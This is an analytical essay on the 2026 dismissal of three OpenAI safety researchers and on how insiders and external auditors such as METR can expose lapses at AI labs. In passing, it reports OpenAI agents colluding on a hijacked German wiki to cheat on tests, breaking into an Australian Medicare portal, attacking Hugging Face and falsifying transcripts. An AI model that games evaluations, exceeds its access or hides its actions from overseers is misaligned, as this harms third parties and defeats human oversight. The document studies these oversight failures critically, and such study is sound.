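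These accounts are consistent with OpenAI's short statement, since "accessing" could refer to Wang's case and "handling" to the other two. They do not establish that these were the only reasons OpenAI gave.

On 8 October the three published a four-page letter. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), citing TechCrunch, reports that it was addressed to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, Safety Advisory Group and Mission Advisory Council. They denied being the source of the Astra article or having any improper contact with METR. They asked OpenAI to preserve its ability to monitor its models, keep its promise to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and protect open discussion between its own safety researchers and others. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI reasoning readable, and according to the letter, he removed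 sensitive details from materials before sharing them.

OpenAI replied the next day that the three had committed a "significant breach of trust" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company told NPR that each had broken its policies more than once, and that the mishandling of information went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. It also provided an internal memo in which a research leader "strongly" agreed with the letter's recommendations and wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns". Both sides therefore say they want the same safety policies, but they disagree about what the three researchers did.

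### Established, alleged and unknown

Nobody disputes that OpenAI dismissed all three, that they worked on safety, or that Korbak's job involved talking to METR. Both sides also say that the company raised the handling of information at the time, although the three think this was a pretext.

The accounts of the phone search and the Signal chats come from press reports, which differ slightly. Free Press Journal writes that "some of them" had been messaging Greenblatt, while *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) describes disappearing messages in the chats of all three. According to *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026), Bloomberg reported that at least some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. It is not publicly known exactly what information OpenAI thinks the three shared, which rules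 it thinks they broke, or whether any of the information was about a safety lapse.

Using disappearing messages is weaker evidence of leaking than it may seem. Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 20% chance that an employee leaked, and that 90% of leakers would use disappearing messages. If half of innocent safety researchers also use them, finding them raises the probability to only 31%. If one in ten does, it rises to 69%. These figures are invented, but the rate among innocent researchers matters most, and people who work on AI security may well use disappearing messages out of habit. The setting also deletes records that could have cleared an innocent employee.

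A rule against sharing "sensitive" information is as open to interpretation as a promise of "sufficient" testing, so both sides may be sincere. Balesni may have believed he had removed every confidential detail from a document, while OpenAI's security staff thought that what remained still revealed too much.

Wang's account should be the easiest to check. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), an opinion piece by three advocates for whistleblowers, adds that Wang opened the email by accident and reported it within minutes. If so, OpenAI should have her request to IT, a log of when she opened the email, and her message reporting it. Together, these records would nearly settle the matter, and the company could show them to Wang without publishing anything. METR could in principle confirm or contradict parts of Korbak's account, but it declined to comment to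 NPR. METR depends on OpenAI's cooperation for its work there, so its silence is hard to interpret.

Even proof that all three broke a rule would not settle whether OpenAI singled them out as critics. Suppose that half of a lab's staff have at some time broken one of its rules on information. If the security team searches only the phones of people who talk to outside safety groups, it will find violations only among them. The lab could then truthfully give a violation as the reason for each dismissal, even though it had investigated only critics. However, a company looking for the source of an article about model design would have good reason to start with people who discuss that subject with outsiders. Knowing whether OpenAI searched anyone else's phone, and how it handled similar violations, would reveal more about its motives than the three personnel files would.

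### Whether the three were whistleblowers

Politicians used the word "whistleblowers" before anyone knew what the three researchers had shared. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, wrote within days that "This looks like they're firing whistleblowers". The researchers say they shared no confidential information and stayed within their jobs. If this is true, they disclosed no wrongdoing to anyone, and OpenAI dismissed them for doing authorised work. That might be unjust, or even retaliation for their opinions, but it would not be punishment for whistleblowing.

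The three would be whistleblowers if OpenAI's suspicion were correct and they had meant to warn of a danger. Telling an outside expert about Astra's design to warn that the model was becoming hard to monitor would be whistleblowing, but describing the same design to get technical advice, or out of enthusiasm, would only be leaking. Calling them whistleblowers therefore means accepting OpenAI's version of what they did and assuming a motive they have not claimed.

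The three have a weaker case in law. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at LawAI, said he had no firm opinion on the dismissals because he did not know what the three had shared or with whom. But he knew of no law that would protect a disclosure to an outside safety organisation, and thought there probably should not be one. The three may also have raised concerns internally, and those disclosures could have some protection if they were about violations of the law.

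When a company invites in an evaluator such as METR, an employee who tells the evaluator about a lapse relies mostly on the company's permission. If the employee and the company understand that permission differently, the employee bears the risk.

Koch and the other two advocates make a stronger accusation, that OpenAI promised to share information with evaluators and then reportedly dismissed people for sharing it. The advocates assume that the promise covered everything the dismissed employees shared. A company can reasonably show METR its records of one incident while forbidding staff to send anyone the design of its next model. Korbak says OpenAI told him it dismissed him only for what he told METR about the incident. If that was the reason, the accusation is fair. OpenAI said the violations went beyond work with an evaluation group, which suggests that contact with the group was only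 part of its complaint.

The case illustrates secrecy more clearly than the other features that weaken whistleblowing, because the same rules governed what the three could tell outsiders and what OpenAI could use against them. It also shows another way an employer can narrow its list of suspects. If 300 employees know a model's design and ten of them regularly talk to outside safety researchers, a press story will direct suspicion at those ten. The case provides little evidence about tacit knowledge or the difficulty of proving that a team skipped a step, since nobody has said that the three reported a skipped step. No published account mentions equity.

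### Congress asks questions and METR returns

On 29 October, Casar and 19 other House Democrats sent Altman 11 sets of questions, with answers due by 13 November. They asked what the three "apparent whistleblowers" had shared, with whom, and why this justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or for talking to safety groups or oversight bodies. This last question is the most useful because the answer could reveal a pattern that can't be seen from any individual case. But the signatories belonged to the minority party and could not compel OpenAI to answer.

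The lawmakers also asked Altman to promise not to dismiss whistleblowers who share safety information. OpenAI already says that it does not dismiss people for raising concerns, so the promise would not have helped in this case unless Altman also specified what counts as safety information and who may receive it.

The researchers had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or restricting outside auditors, but so far it has not. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce as the four organisations that would begin assessments inside the company. The published protocols cover discussions with employees. OpenAI may always have intended to include METR, or the letter and the criticism that followed may have made it harder to drop. Inviting METR back does not show how freely staff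 now talk to it.

### Measuring a chilling effect

In their letter, the three researchers wrote that communications about the dismissals had made former colleagues "afraid to speak". The researchers probably know many of these colleagues well, but they also have an interest in making this claim, and their frightened friends may not be typical of the staff. OpenAI's denial concerns its reasons for the dismissals. Staff could be afraid even if those reasons were good, because they judge their own risk from what they have heard.

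Vague reasons probably spread the fear further. If OpenAI had said that the three sent an outsider a certain diagram, other employees would know not to send diagrams. Because it cited only the mishandling of sensitive information, a cautious employee may avoid outside researchers altogether. A full explanation might reveal the secret OpenAI wanted to protect and further embarrass the three, but the company could still describe the type of conduct to its staff, or give the three a written explanation, as Balesni invited it to do.

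In November, more than two dozen sources spoke to the reporter Madison Mills about unreleased models at OpenAI and Anthropic. This does not rule out a chilling effect, because fear may change how people speak without silencing them completely, which would be harder to notice. An employee who once openly discussed a doubtful test result with a researcher at METR may now say nothing, or may call a journalist and ask for anonymity. Leaks to the press could even increase while useful technical conversations disappear.

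The number of reports to OpenAI's internal channels would be an unreliable measure of employees' fear of speaking up, because small counts vary a lot by chance. If a channel normally receives five reports a quarter, it will receive three or fewer about 27% of the time with no change in behaviour. If it normally receives 20, a proportionally equal fall, to 12 or fewer, happens by chance only about 4% of the time. Reports could also fall because there were fewer problems, or rise in a bad quarter for safety despite widespread fear.

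A survey could do better by asking staff at several labs, before and after the dismissals, what they would do about the same hypothetical lapse. Suppose the share who would mention it to an outside evaluator fell from 60% to 45% at OpenAI and from 58% to 54% elsewhere. The fall at OpenAI would be 11 points larger. This difference would probably understate the effect of the dismissals, because employees at other labs also read the news. The first survey had to happen before October, but AIWI's survey might supply a baseline if enough OpenAI staff answered it before then and named their employer.

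METR could provide more evidence by comparing how many OpenAI employees contacted it unprompted during the August investigation and during the assessments that began in November. Because the two periods differ in length and purpose, it would have to count contacts per week and per employee it worked with. It could also ask employees what had made them hesitate. The figures would be rough, but unlike the letter and the memo, they would describe actual conversations.

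### The insiders who never become a public case

Individual cases are useful for revealing mechanisms. If the reports about the phones are accurate, one case is enough to show that a lab may ask to inspect its employees' private messages, which nobody could have learned from a formal model or a survey about loyalty. The cases cannot show how often such things happen, because people whose reports go well have no reason to publish a letter, and people who keep quiet leave nothing for a journalist to find.

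This distortion could be very large. Imagine that 100 lab employees each see a lapse. Sixty tell nobody, 35 report it confidentially, and five go public. The company punishes three of the 35 and four of the five. A newspaper reader would conclude that reporting leads to punishment 80% of the time, but the rate among all 40 who reported is 17.5%. Even the lower figure might understate the risk for the 60 who said nothing, if they kept quiet because they had the most to fear.

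Reports that never become public may also be the most successful. If an engineer tells a manager on Monday that the biology test ran on the wrong model, and the team repeats it on Tuesday, the public sees only an ordinary release. The public cases therefore don't show that insiders at these labs achieve nothing, nor does a lack of public complaints show that procedures are sound.

Two OpenAI employees warned executives about poor monitoring before the Hugging Face attack, and theirs is a rare case in which internal warnings became public. According to the House Democrats, OpenAI's 31 August reply to an earlier letter from Casar did not mention the warnings. The public learned of them only when *The New York Times* reported them on 29 September. If the executives had listened and turned the monitoring on, there might have been no attack to investigate, and the employees' emails would probably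 still be unknown.

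## Insiders compared with external auditors

External auditors are outside organisations that a company allows to check its models, records or safety procedures. Before the Hugging Face attack, an auditor with access to the two employees' emails about monitoring could have asked OpenAI's executives what they had done in response. Homewood and colleagues propose that auditors check whether each lab follows its safety framework, and by 2025 Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 had promised to commission such reviews. If audits could find skipped steps without insiders' help, insiders' many reasons to keep quiet would matter much less.

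| | Insider | External auditor |
|---|---|---|
| What they see | Their own team's work in detail, including calls and unwritten habits | The records, systems and staff that the company opens to them, often across several teams |
| When | As it happens | Usually afterwards, on agreed dates |
| For how long | Months or years | Days or weeks |
| Who pays them | The company, partly in shares | Usually the company, though some auditors refuse a fee |
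| What they may publish | Very little without breaching a contract | Whatever the agreement allows, often after the company has removed confidential material |
| How the company could mislead them | By keeping them out of meetings and files | By choosing which records, dates and staff they see |
| How credible they are | Convincing if someone can check the details, but open to accusations of a grudge | Generally more credible to outsiders, if the terms of the audit are public |

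### What insiders notice

Insiders know what normally happens, so they can notice when it doesn't. Suppose a lab's biology team has always invited two outside virologists to question a model before release, though no document requires this. If the team leaves them out this time, an auditor reading the test reports will find a result for every test and see nothing missing, but the colleague who usually books the virologists' travel will notice immediately.

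Homewood and colleagues sort an auditor's evidence into four kinds. Structural sources, such as organisation charts and board minutes, describe how a company plans to govern itself. Procedural sources, such as internal reports and approval emails, show how it carries out those plans. Operational sources include staff interviews, meetings and watching people work, and technical sources include test results and system logs. An auditor can use operational sources to learn about the tacit knowledge and unwritten norms that procedural documents leave out. In what they call a "minimalist" review, the auditor uses only structural sources and would have almost no chance of discovering that the virologists never came.

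Insiders can also deter lapses when no auditor is present. A manager who knows when the auditor is coming can tidy the records beforehand, but cannot skip a test without the test team knowing. Suppose six people know about a skipped test and each has a 5% chance of reporting it. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one reports it is 26% (1 − 0.95⁶). If an auditor has turned the safety framework into 60 specific checks and tests a random 15 each year, the chance that the sample includes the skipped test is 25%. The six colleagues are therefore about as likely to expose the manager as this audit is, and the two together have a 45% chance.

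Both figures are probably too high. The six colleagues share the same fears and loyalties, so if one keeps quiet, the others probably will too. The auditor may check the right item but accept a false answer.

How many people know about a violation depends on what the violation is. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) propose six layers of verification that countries could use to check each other's compliance with rules on large AI projects. These include whistleblower programmes and interviews with staff. They consider whistleblower programmes simple and ready to use, but of unclear effectiveness, because success depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are.

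Whistleblowers could help to check whether a developer trained its models as claimed, whether its evaluation results are correct, and whether it is secretly using a known data centre or hiding another. Hiding a data centre full of AI chips would probably require builders, electricians, purchasing staff and engineers to stay silent, whereas the people who ran an evaluation might be able to misreport it by themselves. If 200 people know a secret and each has a 0.5% chance of reporting it, the chance that somebody does is 63%, compared with 3% if six people know. Whistleblowing is therefore probably less effective at exposing a skipped test than at exposing the large secret projects that worry treaty negotiators.

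Scher and Thiergart (2024) are more optimistic in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. They think whistleblower programmes and interviews are likely to be effective for checking many kinds of claim. Both papers draw on earlier research and conversations with experts, so the disagreement is a matter of judgement.

### What auditors add

An auditor can compare several teams, or the same team over several releases, while most insiders know one team well. The auditor's contract can give access to confidential records that an employee could not lawfully send to anyone outside. If the auditor writes down how it chose and analysed those records, a second auditor can repeat the work. Nobody inside the company decides whether the auditor gets promoted. Homewood and colleagues cite research finding that employees improve their performance when they expect an audit,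 so audits themselves have some deterrent effect.

Auditors want to keep their clients. Homewood and colleagues warn that this can make reviews too favourable, especially when a small auditor depends on one large client, although auditors' desire to protect their reputation counters this pressure. In the fraud records, employees exposed more frauds than auditors did, even though auditors examine the accounts of large listed companies every year. This comparison slightly understates auditors' contribution, because the data leave out frauds that audits prevented.

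An auditor with all the necessary skills is also hard to find. Homewood and colleagues rate the four largest accounting firms highly for experience with compliance reviews and poorly for knowledge of frontier AI. Evaluation organisations such as METR and Apollo Research have the opposite strengths. A joint review could combine these strengths, but the contracts would be more complicated and it would be less clear who is responsible for a mistake.

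### Who exposed OpenAI's agent incidents

Three incidents involving OpenAI's agents in 2026 provide a rough test of this comparison. From May, agents used a German wiki for programmers as a message board, where they shared ways to cheat on tests. In June, an agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. In July, agents attacked Hugging Face.

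| Incident | First people known to have noticed | Who made it public |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, 11–13 July | Hugging Face, which told OpenAI | Hugging Face, in July |
| German wiki, from May | The wiki's moderator, who began deleting pages in June | Two outside researchers, through Reuters, on 4 September |
| Medicare portal, 18 June | OpenAI's security team, by 12 August | The Australian government, on 24 September |

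Neither an auditor nor an insider acting alone made any of these incidents public. The researchers Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety non-profit Nightingale, and Cormac Slade Byrd found the wiki. Stan (2026), in *Nobody's monitoring caught OpenAI's German wiki breakout*, stresses that nobody had tipped them off and that they were not auditing OpenAI. According to their description, quoted in a blog post by the software developer Simon Willison, they asked an AI model what kinds of website an agent could write to with a simple web request, then searched the sites it suggested. Days later, Fortune (2026) reported that independent researchers had found several more affected sites.

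These outsiders succeeded because escaped agents leave traces on other people's computers. A similar search would never reveal that a test wasn't run, because the omission leaves no such traces.

Seetharaman and Satter report in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* that, according to two people familiar with the matter, OpenAI officials learned of the wiki weeks before the researchers published and kept it quiet. Four people said that others inside OpenAI, including legal advisers, had resisted attempts to widen the company's investigation. OpenAI said that claims that its legal team had discouraged the investigation were false.

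The outside researchers could connect the agents to OpenAI through usernames and server logs. They had less evidence of what the company's officials knew, apart from repeated visits to the site by OpenAI employees. The information about the company's procedures therefore came from insiders, who spoke anonymously, and OpenAI disputed some of it.

OpenAI's security team found the Medicare breach in a review of "billions" of agent runs (Information Age, *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026). No outsider could have carried out that review. But the company took another 29 days to email the Australian agency, and used an inbox meant for tips from the public. OpenAI said it had wanted to finish investigating first, but admitted it should have shared early findings sooner (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June*, 2026). The Australian government revealed the breach two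 weeks after the email (Coker, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, 2026). The prime minister complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*, 2026).

Some OpenAI staff therefore knew about the Medicare breach for six weeks before the public did, and no employee is known to have disclosed it, though one may have told the board, a US official or a European regulator in confidence. The European Commission has confirmed that it received a report from OpenAI about the wiki but would not say when, according to *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board* (Nolan, 2026). An employee's report could stay out of public view in the same way.

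The law may also have discouraged reports. Nolan writes that no US law required OpenAI to disclose such incidents, whereas the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious ones within 15 days, or two days for the most severe. An employee in California who objected to the company's silence might therefore have had no violation of US law to report.

### Six days inside OpenAI

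After the Hugging Face attack, auditors spent six days at OpenAI in three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They were two METR staff members and Ryan Greenblatt, then of Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that they could examine more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. They also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

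METR found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the main message board and about 700 had joined the attack. SC Magazine UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations* notes that METR's report revealed new details about how the agents communicated. An employee who gave the transcripts to a newspaper would have risked dismissal and a lawsuit. METR could publish its findings because it had OpenAI's permission, and it explained its methods in enough detail for another team with the same data to check them.

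METR's investigation covered seven agreed questions, mostly about what the agents did and why. It excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the quality of OpenAI's own investigation, the company's planned remedies, and whether the attack was part of a broader pattern. METR had no mandate to assess the missing monitoring, which was probably the most important safety-process lapse in the affair. The public learned of the employees' warnings about it from the press, not the auditors.

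*METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (thezvi, 2026) criticizes OpenAI's own report for reflecting little on the company's decisions and safety culture.

A narrow audit scope can exclude important questions. OpenAI's security team had recorded the Medicare breach by 12 August, three days before METR's final visit began. The breach would have been highly relevant to whether the Hugging Face attack was part of a pattern, but that question was outside the audit's scope. I have found no public account of whether anyone at OpenAI told the auditors about the breach.

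METR also depended on OpenAI to select the data. For the first two visits, the company provided about 285 transcripts picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR pointed out the limitations of this set, and OpenAI then supplied a second, overlapping set of 1,196 transcripts based on a simpler search. METR says the return visits substantially deepened its understanding of the incident. An auditor who had accepted the first selection might have published a less accurate report, even if nobody at OpenAI meant to mislead anyone.

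The agents were another source of error because they had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts, apparently only in small tests of the technique. Many transcripts were so long that METR had to leave most of the reading to AI agents, whose judgement it considered much worse than human researchers'. An insider who had worked with these systems for months might have recognised a strange record more quickly, but no employee could have read all 1,300 transcripts either.

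OpenAI paid METR no fee but gave it about $400,000 worth of free model use for the analysis. OpenAI also had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report except the general scope and terms of the investigation. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions other than what is disclosed in the report.

In a footnote, METR adds that it depends on good relations with companies and did not want to discourage them from inviting investigators in future. These concerns affected judgement calls during drafting and redaction, though METR stands by its conclusions. An auditor without a salary or shares from the company can therefore still feel some of the pressure that employees feel.

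### How each depends on the other

An auditor who wants to know what usually happens at a lab has to ask the staff. Homewood and colleagues expect some staff to hold back because they fear retaliation, doubt that anything will change, want to protect their pay or worry about breaking a confidentiality agreement. The paper cites a study in which people were more willing to act dishonestly as a group when they shared the reward. A model release or a rising share price could have the same effect on a whole team.

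Companies may also prefer their staff to say less, because a review showing that a company knew about a danger and did nothing could later help prove negligence in court. Homewood and colleagues suggest private interviews, anonymous surveys, protection for whistleblowers and clear instructions about what staff may tell the auditor. The instructions seem especially important after OpenAI dismissed the researcher who had served as METR's technical contact. Still, Homewood and colleagues cite evidence that employees sometimes tell reviewers about problems they have not shared with senior management.

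Insiders can make an audit much more efficient. In the earlier example, the auditor had a 25% chance of checking the skipped test. If an insider names that test, the auditor can make sure it is among the 15 checked. The other 14 checks partly conceal the tip, but, as in the formal models, an auditor who always follows tips can still expose their source.

An auditor based at the lab could gain some of the insider's knowledge. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) notes that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed full-time inspectors at every US nuclear power plant since 1978. A resident auditor would attend meetings, learn how long tests normally take and hear when people are unhappy with a schedule. Staff could talk to the auditor in passing, without arranging an interview that a manager might notice. But a resident auditor could come to accept the same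 gradual departures from procedure as everyone else, so the auditor's employer would need to rotate its auditors.

Scher also proposes that organisations under a treaty submit regular statements of compliance signed by at least five employees from different divisions. A lab could adapt this by asking five people with direct knowledge to sign, before each release, that all eight tests ran on the final version. Someone who might have kept quiet about a skipped test would have to lie about it in writing, which many people would find harder. The auditor would also know which five people to question first. The signatures would be weak evidence if they came from people in other departments who had trusted the test team.

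### The White House accord and Anthropic's promise

In late September 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Koch and two co-authors write that one of its four provisions committed companies to partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator, and that President Trump called the commitments "morally binding". OpenAI's president signed for the company two days before it dismissed the three safety researchers.

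The commitment, as Koch et al. describe it, is easy to meet. A company could hire an accounting firm to read its organisation charts and board minutes, then announce that it had been reviewed. It could also invite METR on the terms the two agreed for the Hugging Face investigation, which excluded the safeguards. Either reviewer would count as an independent external partner but would probably not find a skipped biology test. The obligation is moral, so an auditor would also have no remedy if the company withheld a log.

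The accord may still have some value. A company that has publicly accepted the principle will find it more awkward to refuse every auditor, and employees can cite the commitment when they ask why no outsider has checked a procedure. But I wouldn't expect the accord to change much unless the companies first agree on what auditors may see and publish.

According to Nolan, Anthropic made a more specific promise that month, to let outside evaluators such as METR verify its safety practices as well as assess its models. METR's terms at OpenAI left out safety practices, so this promise could cover a skipped test. I think it is the more useful of the two commitments if METR can choose which procedures to examine, speak to staff without a manager present and publish an unfavourable conclusion. Without those rights, much of what METR learns might never reach anyone else.

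### The six weaknesses under an audit

Auditing helps most with the problem of secrecy. A contract can let an auditor read records that employees in other teams cannot open and that an insider could not safely take to a regulator. This access also creates a security risk. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. A lab can limit the risk by showing documents in a supervised room and recording which files each auditor opens. But if managers can see that record, they may learn which files an insider told the auditor to read.

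An auditor can also prove more easily that a company skipped a step, because the auditor can ask for the plan, the logs and the approval together and compare them with earlier releases. Vague promises are still a problem, and Homewood and colleagues accept that a reviewer may have to report that it cannot determine whether a company complied. They suggest turning broad commitments into specific controls before the review, such as a requirement that two named people monitor a safety case. If the company writes these controls itself, it can still choose ones that are easy to meet.

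A source on a small team is easier to protect if the auditor interviews everyone who worked on the test. When all six members of the team speak to the auditor privately, the company cannot tell from the interview schedule who revealed the lapse. The findings could still identify the source if they include a detail that only one member knew.

An audit firm can forbid its staff to own shares in the companies they examine, so large shareholdings need not influence its auditors. But the company employees they interview still own shares, and a firm that hopes for another contract has its own financial reason to be lenient.

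An organisation like METR already has some of the tacit knowledge an auditor needs, because it runs its own evaluations and knows what a careful test looks like. It still has to learn a particular team's habits from the people in it. An accounting firm would have to learn those habits and also what a careful test looks like.

Loyalty to a mission affects auditors much as it affects employees. METR worried that harsh findings might discourage companies from inviting investigators after future incidents, which could leave the public less informed. This resembles the employee's argument that exposing a careful lab would help a careless one. The argument is stronger for an auditor, because a company can refuse to invite METR back but cannot so easily do without its own staff. A legal right of access would remove much of this pressure, because the auditor could return without the company's goodwill.
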